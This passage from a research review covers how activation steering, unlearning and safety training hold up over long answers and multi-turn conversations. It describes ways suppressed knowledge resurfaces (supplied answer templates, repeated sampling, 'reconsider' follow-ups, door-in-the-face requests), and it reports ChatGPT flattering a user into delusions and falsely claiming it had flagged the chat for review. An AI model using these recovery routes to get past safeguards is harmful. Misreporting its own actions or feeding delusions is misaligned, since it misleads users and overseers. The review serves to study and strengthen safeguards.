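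In one example, steering was applied only at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal after the steering had stopped, as expected from models' tendency to continue a refusal. Across four models and five tasks, steering for only one or five tokens often kept much of the control, though steering at every token was stronger in some cases.

Two of the tasks are harder to explain by the opening words. Zhu and Zhu steered a model early on to control whether it put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box or wrote it as plain text. The steering still influenced the format after the model had worked through the problem. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through a lasting change in the model's internal state or through the text itself. Vitenko's measurements suggest it is the text, but they concern edits at paragraph breaks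 rather than at the end of the prompt, which later tokens may draw on more heavily.

If brief steering works by producing a refusal, it probably shares the weakness of shallow safety training, because it adds nothing later to bring the model back if the text turns harmful. In the J-Anchor experiments on Qwen3.5, restoring the refusal signal only while the model read a harmful prefill was not enough to keep the rest of the answer safe, which is consistent with this. The effect of steering at the start can last when the text that follows supports it, but brief steering may not be enough when the answer already contains 500 harmful tokens. Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer answers and on tasks that need control at several stages.

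### Twenty turns with a steered model

In a conversation, both the cache and the text keep growing, so even steering that works throughout one answer may fail later. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards one of five concepts, such as islands or the regulation of medicines, and held 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method. After the opening question, the user's messages were a fixed series of follow-ups that depended on the earlier replies. The edited keys and values stayed in the cache throughout.

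One of the methods was contrastive activation addition, which uses the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. The difference can include incidental features of the example texts, such as their style or subject, and steering then adds these at every token as well. The team's own method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to filter them out. It uses

v = P(μ − μ_G),

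where μ is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the mean of the averages for all concepts. The projection P keeps only certain directions, which are the leading eigenvectors of S − rS̄. Here S is a matrix that records how the target's activations spread around μ_G, S̄ is the average of the same matrix over the other concepts, and r sets how heavily the method penalises spread that they share. In a separate experiment, the team deliberately gave most of the example texts the same subject. The score for steering without the projection fell by 46%, and the score with it by 12%.

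A judge model rated each reply in the long conversations from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns. Linear-AcT transforms activations to match their distribution in texts with the concept.

| | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
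| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No intervention | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The combined scores fall for different reasons. Contrastive activation addition continued to work, keeping the concept in about half of the replies, but its side effects made the text collapse into repetitive loops. With a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation, every reply stayed fluent but the concept gradually disappeared, so only this decline looks like an intervention wearing off.

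Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings based on the first turn. Weaker steering might have kept replies fluent for longer under contrastive activation addition, but with the concept expressed less often. Each figure is based on about 90 replies, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

*DIAL* (2026) offers the fading of instructions as a reason to edit activations at every token. Its method trains a small network that reads an instruction and computes a direction u and a threshold τ for each token. If the activation's component along u falls short of τ, the method adds the missing amount:

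h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) u,

and it may then rescale the result. An activation that already meets the threshold needs no push, so the strength adapts to the conversation. The training used only single replies, but *DIAL* reports that the method also has an advantage over a one-off instruction in conversations of several turns.

Experiments that add a concept count how often it appears, but a safeguard can fail through a single harmful reply. If steering suppressed a harm in 98% of replies, the rate at which the covariance method kept its concept at the end, and lapses were independent, about a third of 20-turn conversations would still contain at least one harmful reply. When steering damages fluency, the garbled text is useless to someone who wants a concept in it, but it seldom contains usable dangerous instructions. A safety test that counts only harmful replies could therefore rate a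 broken model as safe.

### Steering against a harmful instruction

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran the conversations closest to a safety test, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it either to deflect questions about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be dismissive of people in distress. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

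In the uniform version of their method, the software adds the same vector at every token. The selective versions first measure each activation's component along the steering direction, ρ = h·v̂, and compare it with a threshold m that separates the desired behaviour from its opposite. They leave the activation alone if ρ is at least m. Otherwise, one version moves ρ to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

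h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂.

If α = 1 and m = 0, a token at −3 moves to +3, while a token at −0.1 moves only to +0.1. So the push is largest where the activation is furthest from the desired behaviour.

On single questions, all three versions of steering recovered much of the lost behaviour. At the best layers, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores about 71 to 78, and the text stayed coherent. For longer conversations, a second copy of the model played the user. In 20 five-turn conversations, it asked about one concealed aspect of the mistake per turn, and in 40 ten-turn conversations, it played a distressed person. Uniform steering led to heavy repetition, both within replies and across turns. The selective versions led to much less repetition and maintained honesty and compassion.

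As in the 20-turn test, constant steering damaged the writing before it lost its influence on content. The result does not show how much of the late honesty came from the steering. The malicious instruction was a system prompt, and a system prompt's influence can fade, so some honesty might have returned without any intervention. A comparison with unsteered conversations at the same turn would show whether it did. Ten turns is also a short test for a safeguard that has to work in conversations of fifty turns or more.

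Testing whether an effect outlasts the steering requires switching the steering off partway through a conversation. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, steering it towards empathy. On a five-point scale, human raters gave conversations an average of 3.44 with steering throughout, 3.37 when steering came first and then stopped, 3.16 when it started later, and 3.08 without it. We would expect this order if early steering had a lasting effect, but with only 10 to 38 rated items per condition, none of the differences was statistically significant.

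## Where unlearned knowledge reappears

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, whereas steering only suppresses what the model could still write. A model that has lost a fact cannot recall it later in a response or conversation, or in its reasoning trace. It can only guess the fact or read it in the prompt. If a model fails to state a fact at first but recalls it later, the training suppressed the fact without removing it.

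### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Most experiments on later recall use one of three methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) or representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). All three train on a forget set, the data the model is meant to unlearn. Most versions also use a retain set of other text to preserve the model's other abilities.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. For a question x with answer y in the forget set, it minimises

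L_f = log P(y | x),

so each update makes the answer less likely. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the training never reaches a natural end, and too much of it ruins the model's other abilities. Researchers therefore often add ordinary training on the retain set, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions there.

NPO eases off as the answer becomes unlikely. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

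L_f = (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ),

where β is a positive constant. Training starts at r = 1, where NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. After that, its push is 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times as strong. With β = 1, an answer that has become 100 times less likely gets about 2% of the push it would get from gradient ascent. However, r depends on the answer as a whole. NPO therefore also eases off when a few words have become very unlikely and the rest of the answer is unchanged.

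RMU works on activations. Let M(x) be the activations at a chosen layer while the model reads text x, and M₀(x) the original model's activations for the same text. RMU minimises a weighted sum of

L_f = ‖M(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set and L_r = ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² on the retain set,

where u is a random vector and c sets its length. Text on the forgotten topic then produces activations that mean little to the later layers, while other text produces its usual activations.

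*SoK* (2025), a survey, counts methods based on gradient ascent among those intended to remove knowledge. In practice, they often only suppress it.

### Later in the same answer

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, measured which words of an answer unlearning suppresses. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of those authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can know their names only from this training. Some questions give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. The expected answer repeats those details in a stock sentence, which Yoon and colleagues call the template, and gives the name at the end.

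Training can make a full answer unlikely by suppressing only its opening, as with the first token of a harmful answer. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template words than on the names, so the training mainly suppressed the template.

To check this, the team asked the unlearned model the same questions and supplied the template up to the name. The template contains only the birthplace and date already in the question, so it gives no clue to the name. With this opening, the model completed the exact name at a rate of about 0.9, which probably means nine of the forget set's ten authors. Without it, the model produced none of the names after enough unlearning. The weights and questions were the same in both conditions, so the supplied opening must account for the difference.

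Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain why unlearned answers reappear. In an example from *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a model trained without the forget set is asked for the author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. It invents the name "Amos Golan", but the name in TOFU is Moshe Ben-David.

The name questions in TOFU nearly all have the same form, so every example in the forget set trains the model against the template words, while far fewer train it against each name. Yoon and colleagues tested whether this uniformity was the cause by having GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning. The losses on the template and the name then rose at similar rates. When the team supplied the template, the model gave the name at a rate of 0.3 after 25 updates and 0.0 in later measurements, no more often than without the template. Unlearning also took fewer updates,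 which did less damage to the model. Its answers about the other 190 authors scored 0.41 for how well they matched the reference answers, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions.

Unlearning on uniform questions thus works much like shallow safety training, by making the opening of an answer unlikely. Unlearning on varied questions suppressed the name itself. Books and web pages are less repetitive than TOFU, so the template effect may be weaker when a developer unlearns ordinary text. The rate at which ordinary answers leak is also lower than 0.9, because the model seldom writes the template by itself after unlearning.

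Further training can restore the template. In one test, 23 updates on name questions about other authors brought back 80% of the forgotten names, while 23 updates on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back none. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless data in the same format could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

Some evidence suggests that models lose surface wording first in other settings too. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) moved step by step along the straight line from a model's original weights to its unlearned weights. The model first lost its ability to reproduce the text, and deeper forgetting came later along the line. Developers who stop training as soon as the model no longer recites the forget set may therefore stop before it has lost the facts.

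Prefix-aware localised unlearning, a recent method, is designed to change predictions mainly at an answer's first tokens. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* that it cut accuracy on direct questions by 80% for Qwen3-14B but only 21% for Llama-3.1-8B. Their test does not give the model the start of an answer, so it cannot show whether the facts remain available later in the answer.

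### In the reasoning trace

Wang and colleagues found relevant information in 72.5% of the distilled 8B model's traces before RMU and 19.7% afterwards. For a 14B model, the share fell from 86.5% to 31.2%. Accuracy of the 8B model's final answers fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. RMU therefore reduced leakage in both the answers and the traces, though less completely in the traces, rather than moving the knowledge from the former to the latter.

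Some of the remaining leakage may not come from memory. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also counted a trace as leaking if the model correctly ruled out a wrong option in it, which a careful reader can sometimes do without specialist knowledge. Judging the traces of a model that had never seen the forgotten material would show how much leakage to expect without memory.

Wang and colleagues then applied RMU's scrambling to reasoning traces as well as to the forget set. The share of traces that leaked fell to 1.0% for the 8B model and to zero for the 14B model. But scrambling the traces alone also destroyed the 8B model's ability to reason, and it answered no questions correctly on three tests of mathematics and science. The team prevented this by adding a term that keeps the activations on mathematical reasoning close to the original ones. The model then solved 84.2% of problems on a standard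 mathematics test, compared with 86.0% before unlearning. So preventing leaks in the trace does not require giving up the model's ability to reason.

If a fact is missing from a model's answer but appears in its reasoning trace, the weights seem to still store it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this inference in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They taught a distilled 7B reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. In the training examples, the trace recited the author's biography before the answer did. They then applied NPO to the answers only, so nothing in the unlearning penalised reciting the biography in the trace. To test recall, they gave the model the first six words of each phrase and searched the trace and the answer separately for the whole phrase.

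After 1,600 updates, the phrase appeared in 83% of traces and 60% of answers. When the team kept the weights the same but replaced the model's trace with a short neutral sentence, the phrase appeared in only 37% of answers. With an empty trace, it appeared in 20%. How often the answer contains the phrase therefore depends on the trace's content as well as on what the weights store, so the 23-point gap between traces and answers does not by itself show hidden memory.

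A second training run with a different random seed gave the opposite result. The phrase appeared in 68% of answers after the model's own traces, and in 98–100% when the team replaced or emptied the trace. The weights clearly still stored the phrases, and the model's own traces made it less likely to produce them. The gap between trace and answer was similar in the two runs (23 and 18 points), so its size does not show how much the model retains.

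In the first run, 14 phrases appeared in the trace but not in the answer. For 12 of them, the answer repeated the supplied words and stopped. The model had learned to stop there, which looks like forgetting when you search the answer only for the full phrase.

The software that separates trace from answer can cause larger errors. On a distilled 8B Llama model, NPO did not reduce recall in the answers, but the model left out the marker that ends the trace in at least 60% of its outputs. The team counted these outputs entirely as answer, which gave a gap of −92 points. Counting them entirely as trace would have given +92 points.

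The audit does not overturn the finding by Wang and colleagues, who used RMU and a judge that assesses meaning. But one of their results also makes it unclear where a trace ends. When they supplied an empty trace, 18.9% of outputs still leaked through reasoning, presumably because the model kept reasoning after the trace's formal end. Li and colleagues recommend repeating every test with a fixed trace. If the answers change as much as they did here, the gap between trace and answer cannot be used to measure memory.

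### When the user questions an answer

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether forgotten knowledge returns in a second turn. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge, with two open chat models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. After the model had answered a question, they tried three follow-ups:

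- If the answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked for the correct option.
- They did the same but also barred the model from choosing its first answer again.
- They asked the model to reconsider, without indicating whether its answer was right.

The table shows the share of all questions with a correct final answer. In the two conditions with error feedback, questions answered correctly the first time stay correct.

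| | First answer | Told it was wrong | Told, first answer barred | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, picks at random | 25% | up to 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Llama** | | | | |
| Untreated | 66.9% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 41.5% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 25.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% | 48.0% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 47.8% |
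| RMU | 26.9% | 31.9% | 53.8% | 26.8% |
| **Zephyr** | | | | |
| Untreated | 62.8% | 81.5% | 81.9% | 55.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.9% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 28.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 25.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 32.7% |
| NPO | 24.7% | 54.3% | 69.2% | 25.1% |
| RMU | 32.1% | 39.8% | 55.8% | 29.2% |

Telling a model that its answer is wrong lets it rule out that option. A model guessing at random on four-option questions gets 25% right at first. On the other 75%, it then picks the right answer from the remaining three options a third of the time, so its final score is 25% + 75%/3 = 50%. Llama's rise from 25.7% to 72.0% therefore overstates the return of knowledge, because up to 25 points of it could come from elimination alone.

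Even so, by one measure, gradient ascent left most of Llama's biology knowledge in place. With its first answer barred, the model chose correctly among the remaining three options 66.8% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. The untreated model's scores suggest, by a rough calculation, that it would get about 72% with one wrong option removed at random.

However, random guessing is too low a baseline for these questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions. Someone who knew no biology would get roughly half of the three-option questions right by always choosing the longest remaining option, but the unlearned Llama did better than that.

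Asking the model to reconsider is a cleaner test because it gives the model no information about its first answer. The chance level stays at 25%, and the untreated Llama did slightly worse after the request, so reconsidering does not raise accuracy by itself. The Llama treated with gradient ascent and retain training rose from 25.7% to 48.0% after the request, recovering just over half of the accuracy it had lost.

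The model changed only 25.5% of its answers, yet its score rose by 22.3 percentage points. Each change can add at most one correct answer, so at least 87% of the changes must have ended on the correct option. Guessing by length is very unlikely to produce that rate, which strengthens the case that the model had retained the knowledge.

Zephyr recovered much less when asked to reconsider. With the same training, its accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 32.7%, about a fifth of what it had lost, and with NPO alone it hardly changed. When Pan and Wang barred its first answer, Zephyr chose correctly among three options about 60% of the time, so the knowledge was still there, but a vague request was not enough to make the model use it. The request lowered even the untreated Zephyr's accuracy by 7.5 points, so it may work poorly on this model.

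RMU was the most stable method. After RMU, Llama scored 26.8% when asked to reconsider, and it changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. After gradient ascent with retain training, it changed 90.3%. Pan and Wang interpret RMU's stability as rigidity, meaning that the model responds less to correction but has not necessarily lost the knowledge. They see a similar pattern with stronger versions of gradient ascent and NPO, where second answers become less accurate as the models stop revising their first ones.

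Their own results suggest that rigidity does not fully explain RMU's effect. When software barred the models from sticking to their first answer, Llama after RMU chose correctly among the other three options only 36.8% of the time, and Zephyr 34.9%, both close to the 33% expected by chance. Unlike the models trained with gradient ascent, these models could not use the knowledge even when forced to choose again. This does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since scrambled activations may still contain information that another prompt or more training could recover.

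The pattern is less clear for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Llama with gradient ascent and retain training rose only from 24.8% to 27.7% when asked to reconsider, but the untreated model had scored just 40.7%, so there was less to recover. Some apparent recoveries may also come from guessing the longest option. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack raised an unlearned model's accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven.

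### Whether 25% meant forgetting

A model that gives the same letter for every question on WMDP scores about 25%, whatever it knows. Evaluators still usually take a low score as a sign of forgetting, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) states the rule that lower accuracy means stronger unlearning. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score of 22.97% first looked like a catastrophic loss of knowledge.

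The same failure probably explains several of the first-round scores that Pan and Wang report. They do not say how often the models chose each letter, but identical scores recur across models. On the cybersecurity questions, five versions of Zephyr, trained with different objectives, all scored 26.57%. Separately trained models would be unlikely to get the same number of questions right unless they gave nearly the same letters.

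The MMLU results support the same conclusion. Llama's score fell from 57.4% to between 24.8% and 30.0% after the various forms of gradient ascent and NPO. These models could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, so their loss was not specific to biology. After RMU, Llama still scored 55.2% on MMLU, which makes its low score on hazardous biology much better evidence of targeted unlearning.

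Reisizadeh and colleagues found related damage in their own version of Zephyr trained with NPO. The model scored 26% on WMDP no matter how they sampled its answers. When they added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. When asked to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish.

A collapse onto one option would explain why a second turn could have such a large effect. If the training mainly disrupted the model's first choice of letter, any follow-up that moves it off that letter lets it use knowledge it had all along. The first score of 25% would then reflect this disruption rather than forgetting, and the later score would show that the model had forgotten little.

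The way a test scores answers also affects how much knowledge seems to return. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models to see whether they would recover. The models returned to their original accuracy when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but recovered much less when it compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Pan and Wang compared only letters, so part of the recovery they measured may be in the models' ability to choose letters. Open-ended questions would show whether a user could get the information.

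### After five unrelated questions

Pan and Wang also tested whether earlier conversation weakens unlearning when nobody challenges the answer. A simulated user asked the model five questions before the test question. After each of the five answers, the user said whether it was right and, if it was not, gave the correct one. The five questions came either from WMDP or from MMLU's sociology section, with or without answer options.

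After gradient ascent with retain training, all four kinds of conversation raised Llama's score on the hazardous biology questions by nearly the same amount, from 26.5% to between 30.3% and 31.0%. Five sociology questions raised the score about as much as five questions on hazardous biology did. The sociology questions contained none of the forgotten material, so they cannot have taught it to the model again.

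The rise is small, and weakened unlearning doesn't explain all of it. The untreated Llama also gained 1.7 to 3.2 points after the sociology questions. The unlearned model gained about four points on MMLU too, so the conversation probably restored some of its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, including biology questions.

For Zephyr, the format of the earlier questions mattered more. After gradient ascent with retain training, its score rose from 25.5% to 31.0% when sociology questions with answer options came first, but only to 26.6% when the same questions came without options. This resembles the template effect in TOFU, because in both cases practice with the right format helps the model use what it still knows.

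The experiment compares no earlier questions with five, so it shows that earlier dialogue can matter, but not that unlearning wears off steadily as a conversation goes on. Asking the same question after one, five, twenty and fifty unrelated turns would test whether it does.

With RMU, asking hazardous questions earlier in the conversation made the suppression stronger. After five WMDP questions, Llama's score on the biology test fell from 27.2% to 24.7%. Its MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 22.95%, almost the same as that of the compressed model that answered "A" nearly every time. After sociology questions, its MMLU score rose to about 61%. The drop probably occurs because hazardous questions produce scrambled activations, which affect later tokens through the cache. RMU's effect did not fade in these conversations, but it spread to subjects the model was supposed to keep.

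### Repeated samples, indirect questions and supplied facts

A user can also ask the same question many times in separate conversations. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with Leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

Leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where S_j measures how much of the forgotten information answer j contains. If each answer simply leaks or does not, Leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. To estimate it, the team sampled n = 200 answers to each question and counted the number c that leaked. The estimate is then

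1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. This is the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one leak.

The table shows results on TOFU for a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A response leaks if a reader could infer the correct answer from it. RULE, the team's own method, samples many responses during training and adds those that leak to the forget set.

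| Questions with at least one leaking answer | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Trained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

After unlearning with NPO, the model gives the correct answer at least once in 128 samples for three quarters of the questions. A model that never saw the answers does so for 62%, because some questions are easy to guess in that many attempts, so only the difference of about 12 percentage points is evidence of remaining memory. After RULE, the figure is 4.1%, far below that of the model that never saw the answers. RULE therefore blocks correct guesses as well as memories. This may be useful for safety, but it differs from the stated aim of unlearning, which is to match a model trained without the data.

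Leak@k scores on WMDP need even more careful interpretation when they count correct multiple-choice answers, because someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. The team's test with free-form answers is more informative. RMU leaked almost nothing when there was little randomness in the sampling, but with more randomness, leakage rose clearly with the number of samples. RMU's stability across two turns therefore does not mean that the model never reveals the information.

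When a model is sampled repeatedly from the same prompt, each response is generated without the earlier ones in context, so the 128th is no more likely to leak unlearned knowledge than the first. In a conversation, however, earlier replies and corrections can change the probability of a leak at the next turn.

Both kinds of leakage can occur when unlearning suppresses the opening of an answer but not what follows. Random sampling can then produce the opening without anyone supplying it. In an invented example, unlearning reduces the chance that the model begins with the usual template to 1%, but the correct name still follows the template 90% of the time. A single sample reveals the name 0.9% of the time, but 128 samples reveal it at least once 69% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues show an answer of this kind, in which the forgotten information becomes very likely once the model happens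 to sample its first token.

Training against the stored information may help keep unlearned knowledge from reappearing. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes training a model so that a probe cannot read the forgotten information from the model's activations. It reports better results than existing methods on Leak@k and after further training.

An indirect question can also bring back a fact that a direct question does not. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer states an actor's nationality but still names the continent his country is in. NPO cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 71.9% on direct questions, but by only 26.8% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. If a user first asks such a question at turn 10, the leak comes late because the question did, and the same question might have caused it just as easily at turn 1.

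Finally, the user may put the forgotten information back into the prompt. If a user pastes in a forgotten passage and the model summarises it, the information comes from the prompt, not from the model's memory. Conversations about the forgotten topic can do this less obviously, because corrections and examples supply related facts. In Pan and Wang's experiments, the untreated Llama gained more from earlier WMDP questions with answer options (6.6 points) than from sociology questions in the same format (1.7 points), so the related material helped even a model that had unlearned nothing. Running the same conversation on a model trained without the forget set would show whether an answer came from the conversation, in which case that model would give it too, or was still in the unlearned model's weights, in which case only the unlearned model would.

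## What long conversations do to safety training

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens or how many messages it takes.

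A conversation does not change a model's weights, so any loss of safety over a long conversation must come from how the trained model responds to longer text.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also added safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about risks in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT receives these notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI then tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated conversations.

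| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, or say how long the conversations were. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

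The tests also address a different problem from the one in the hotline example. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern. A model can miss such a pattern even if it treats every request as it would have at the start of the conversation. In the hotline example, the danger was plain from the first mention, which ChatGPT handled well. The gains are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT makes better use of earlier warnings, but much weaker evidence that a safe response now lasts.

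### One conversation of a million words

In the best-known case of a long conversation going wrong, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks for nearly a month in 2025 to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Fortune (2025) describes Steven Adler as a former OpenAI safety researcher. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

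Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop to detect such behaviour. According to Futurism, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that these figures come from one sample of 200 messages.

An average over 200 messages cannot show whether a safeguard wore off. ChatGPT may have agreed with Brooks as readily on the first day as on the last. To find out, researchers would have to compare its early and late messages, and do the same for long conversations that ended well. Brooks's conversation became known because it went badly, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

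Chat logs from many users suggest that his experience was not unique. Futurism reports that one study of such logs found flattery or excessive agreement in more than 70% of chatbot messages, though this figure too is an average over whole conversations. Stanford researchers who studied logs of delusional conversations found that many participants went through repeated crises while chatting. They doubt that hotline numbers are enough, so even the first reply in OpenAI's example may protect users less than it seems to.

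### Three explanations and what they predict

An instruction at the start of a conversation may lose influence as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds. They suggested that attention decay contributed, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains as the original instruction carrying less weight in the model's computation as the conversation grows. The weakening effect of system prompts in the 20-turn steering experiment is consistent with this explanation.

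Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so distance cannot weaken it the way it can weaken an instruction in the text. The nearest equivalent is that a model trained to be safe in short exchanges may not apply that training in long ones.

Another explanation is that the model stays consistent with its own earlier replies, just as it tends to continue an answer as it began. If so, each concession or refusal makes another of the same kind more likely.

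A third possible cause is the user's messages, which can add pressure, disguise a purpose or supply missing information. All three explanations may be partly right, but they predict different results when an experimenter edits the earlier conversation and keeps the final request the same.

| Change before the final request | If instructions fade | If the model stays consistent | If the user's messages matter |
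|---|---|---|---|
| Add twenty neutral turns | Less safe | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the model's concessions with refusals | Little change | Safer | Little change |
| Repeat the safety instruction | Safer | Little change | Little change |
| Put all the user's messages into one prompt | Safer | Safer | Little change |

### The same request after different turns

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compares conversations that end with exactly the same message. Its main test uses 60 questions that ask for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserves a serious accusation. In one condition, the user first makes a much larger request, asking the model to rank all the institutions, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. The model usually refuses, and the user then asks for just one opinion.

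| Share of questions answered | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Across all nine models, the harmless question lowered compliance by an average of 17.8 percentage points. One earlier harmless turn made little difference to the safety check in *ALTSTEER* (2026), a steering method. The check responded to 89.5% of harmful requests after that turn, compared with 93.0% without it.

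The paper explains the effect of making a larger request first in terms of consistency. A model that has refused to present a ranking as fact can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself, but it would contradict itself by providing part of the same content it had refused to provide. Requests from public benchmarks mostly ask for something usable, such as instructions or code. On these, no model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

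The results fit this reading, but the experiment does not isolate it. The larger request changes both the user's message and the model's reply, so either could be responsible. Two turns are also too few to test whether an instruction's influence fades with distance. The much longer conversations of Salmani and Lewis suggest that the accumulated history is responsible, but that history also contains both the user's messages and the model's replies.

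### Drift from the assistant's usual manner

Research on persona drift asks whether a model gradually stops behaving like the assistant its developer trained. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated length from content using records of real programming sessions. They copied the conversation at 12 points in a session of 1,242 user turns and asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They put the same questions to the model after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift is

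Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

A model that has not drifted might say it has no preferences after both the filler and the real session, while a model that has drifted says this after the filler but picks Python after the real session.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 by almost nothing. Among the newer models the team added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Newer models are therefore not always more stable, and drift is not inevitable.

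The timing of the drift counts against slow fading. In a larger set of 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then declined slightly. Most of these measurements limited the model to a window of about 30,000 characters, which could hide an effect of total length, but the same pattern appeared with untruncated text. Sessions with shuffled contents, or taken from unrelated work, caused about as much drift, whereas a gradual build-up in which each reply leads to the next would depend on the order.

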